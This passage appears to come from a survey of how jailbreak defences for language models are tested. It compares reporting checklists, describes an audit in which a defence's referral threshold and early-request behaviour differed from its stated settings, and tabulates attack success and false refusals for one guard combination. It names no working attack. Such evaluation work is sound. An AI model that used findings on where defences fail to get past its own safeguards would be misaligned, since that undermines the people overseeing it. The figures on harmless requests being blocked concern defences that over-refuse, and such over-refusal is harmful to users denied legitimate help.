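Common protocols will not cover every new defence, so some researchers have proposed rules for reporting ordinary tests. Chouldechova and colleagues, building on their two conditions for comparing success rates, recommend that testers define what they want to measure, compare only quantities of the same kind, check that the goals are harmful, and assess the judge separately for each system and attack.

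Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş condensed the audit of their own defence into a ten-item reporting checklist, which they think other developers could adopt using data they already have. The checklist covers what ran and how the software recorded it. They want developers to report counts for every outcome, give separate results for each source of items, and release a record of each decision.

Two problems in their audit show why the individual records matter. The released code contained four possible thresholds above which the defence would refer an item to a person. Its settings files selected 0.42, but traces in the recorded scores pointed to 0.36, so anyone who rebuilt the defence with those settings would have tested a different version.

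The defence also changed during the test, because its threshold-adjusting component used different values for roughly the first 50 requests. Because the test set contained many duplicates, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could see that 13 groups of identical texts had received different decisions depending on when they arrived. Neither the totals nor the description of the defence showed this.

The two sets of rules catch different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues start with definitions because even a perfect record of every decision would not reveal that a supposedly harmful goal was harmless. But clear definitions would not have revealed that the thresholds changed after the first requests. Chouldechova and colleagues' four recommendations also cover only attacks, so a developer could follow all of them and never test a harmless request.

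### The rules applied to one defence

Luo and Han's largest combination is a useful case, because their paper gives far more detail than most. The questions below draw on both sets of recommendations, with one about harmless requests:

| Question | Answer for Luo and Han's largest combination |
|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack? | The HarmBench judge's verdict, with no separate written policy |
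| Did the defences face the same test? | Yes, the same five attacks with the same numbers of attempts |
| Are all the goals harmful? | Unclear; Luo and Han suspect that some no longer break current policies |
| How often does the judge err? | It agreed with people on 82% of sampled answers without a defence and 90% with one, but there is no figure for each combination |
| What counts as a block? | A rejection by any guard in the combination |
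| How many harmless requests does it stop? | 19 or 20 of XSTest's 250, depending on the model |
| Which versions ran? | The paper lists them, but the guards had no common FPR |
| Did the guards train on these attacks or goals? | The paper gives no answer |
| Can others check individual results? | Only by rerunning the public code, since Luo and Han withhold the harmful answers |

This is a good result for a published defence, but the missing individual results make one of the main comparisons hard to judge. Adding the safety reminder raised the average reduction from 95.9% to 97.4% and lowered answer quality by about one percentage point. With the reminder, 25 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, compared with 41 without it. The p-value would be about 0.045 if the 1,000 results were independent, but they are not, because each of the 100 goals was tested ten times, with five attacks on each of two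 models.

A reader would need to compare the two versions goal by goal to judge whether the reminder is worth including. Luo and Han have good reason not to release the harmful answers, but a list of goal numbers and verdicts would allow this comparison without releasing any harmful text.
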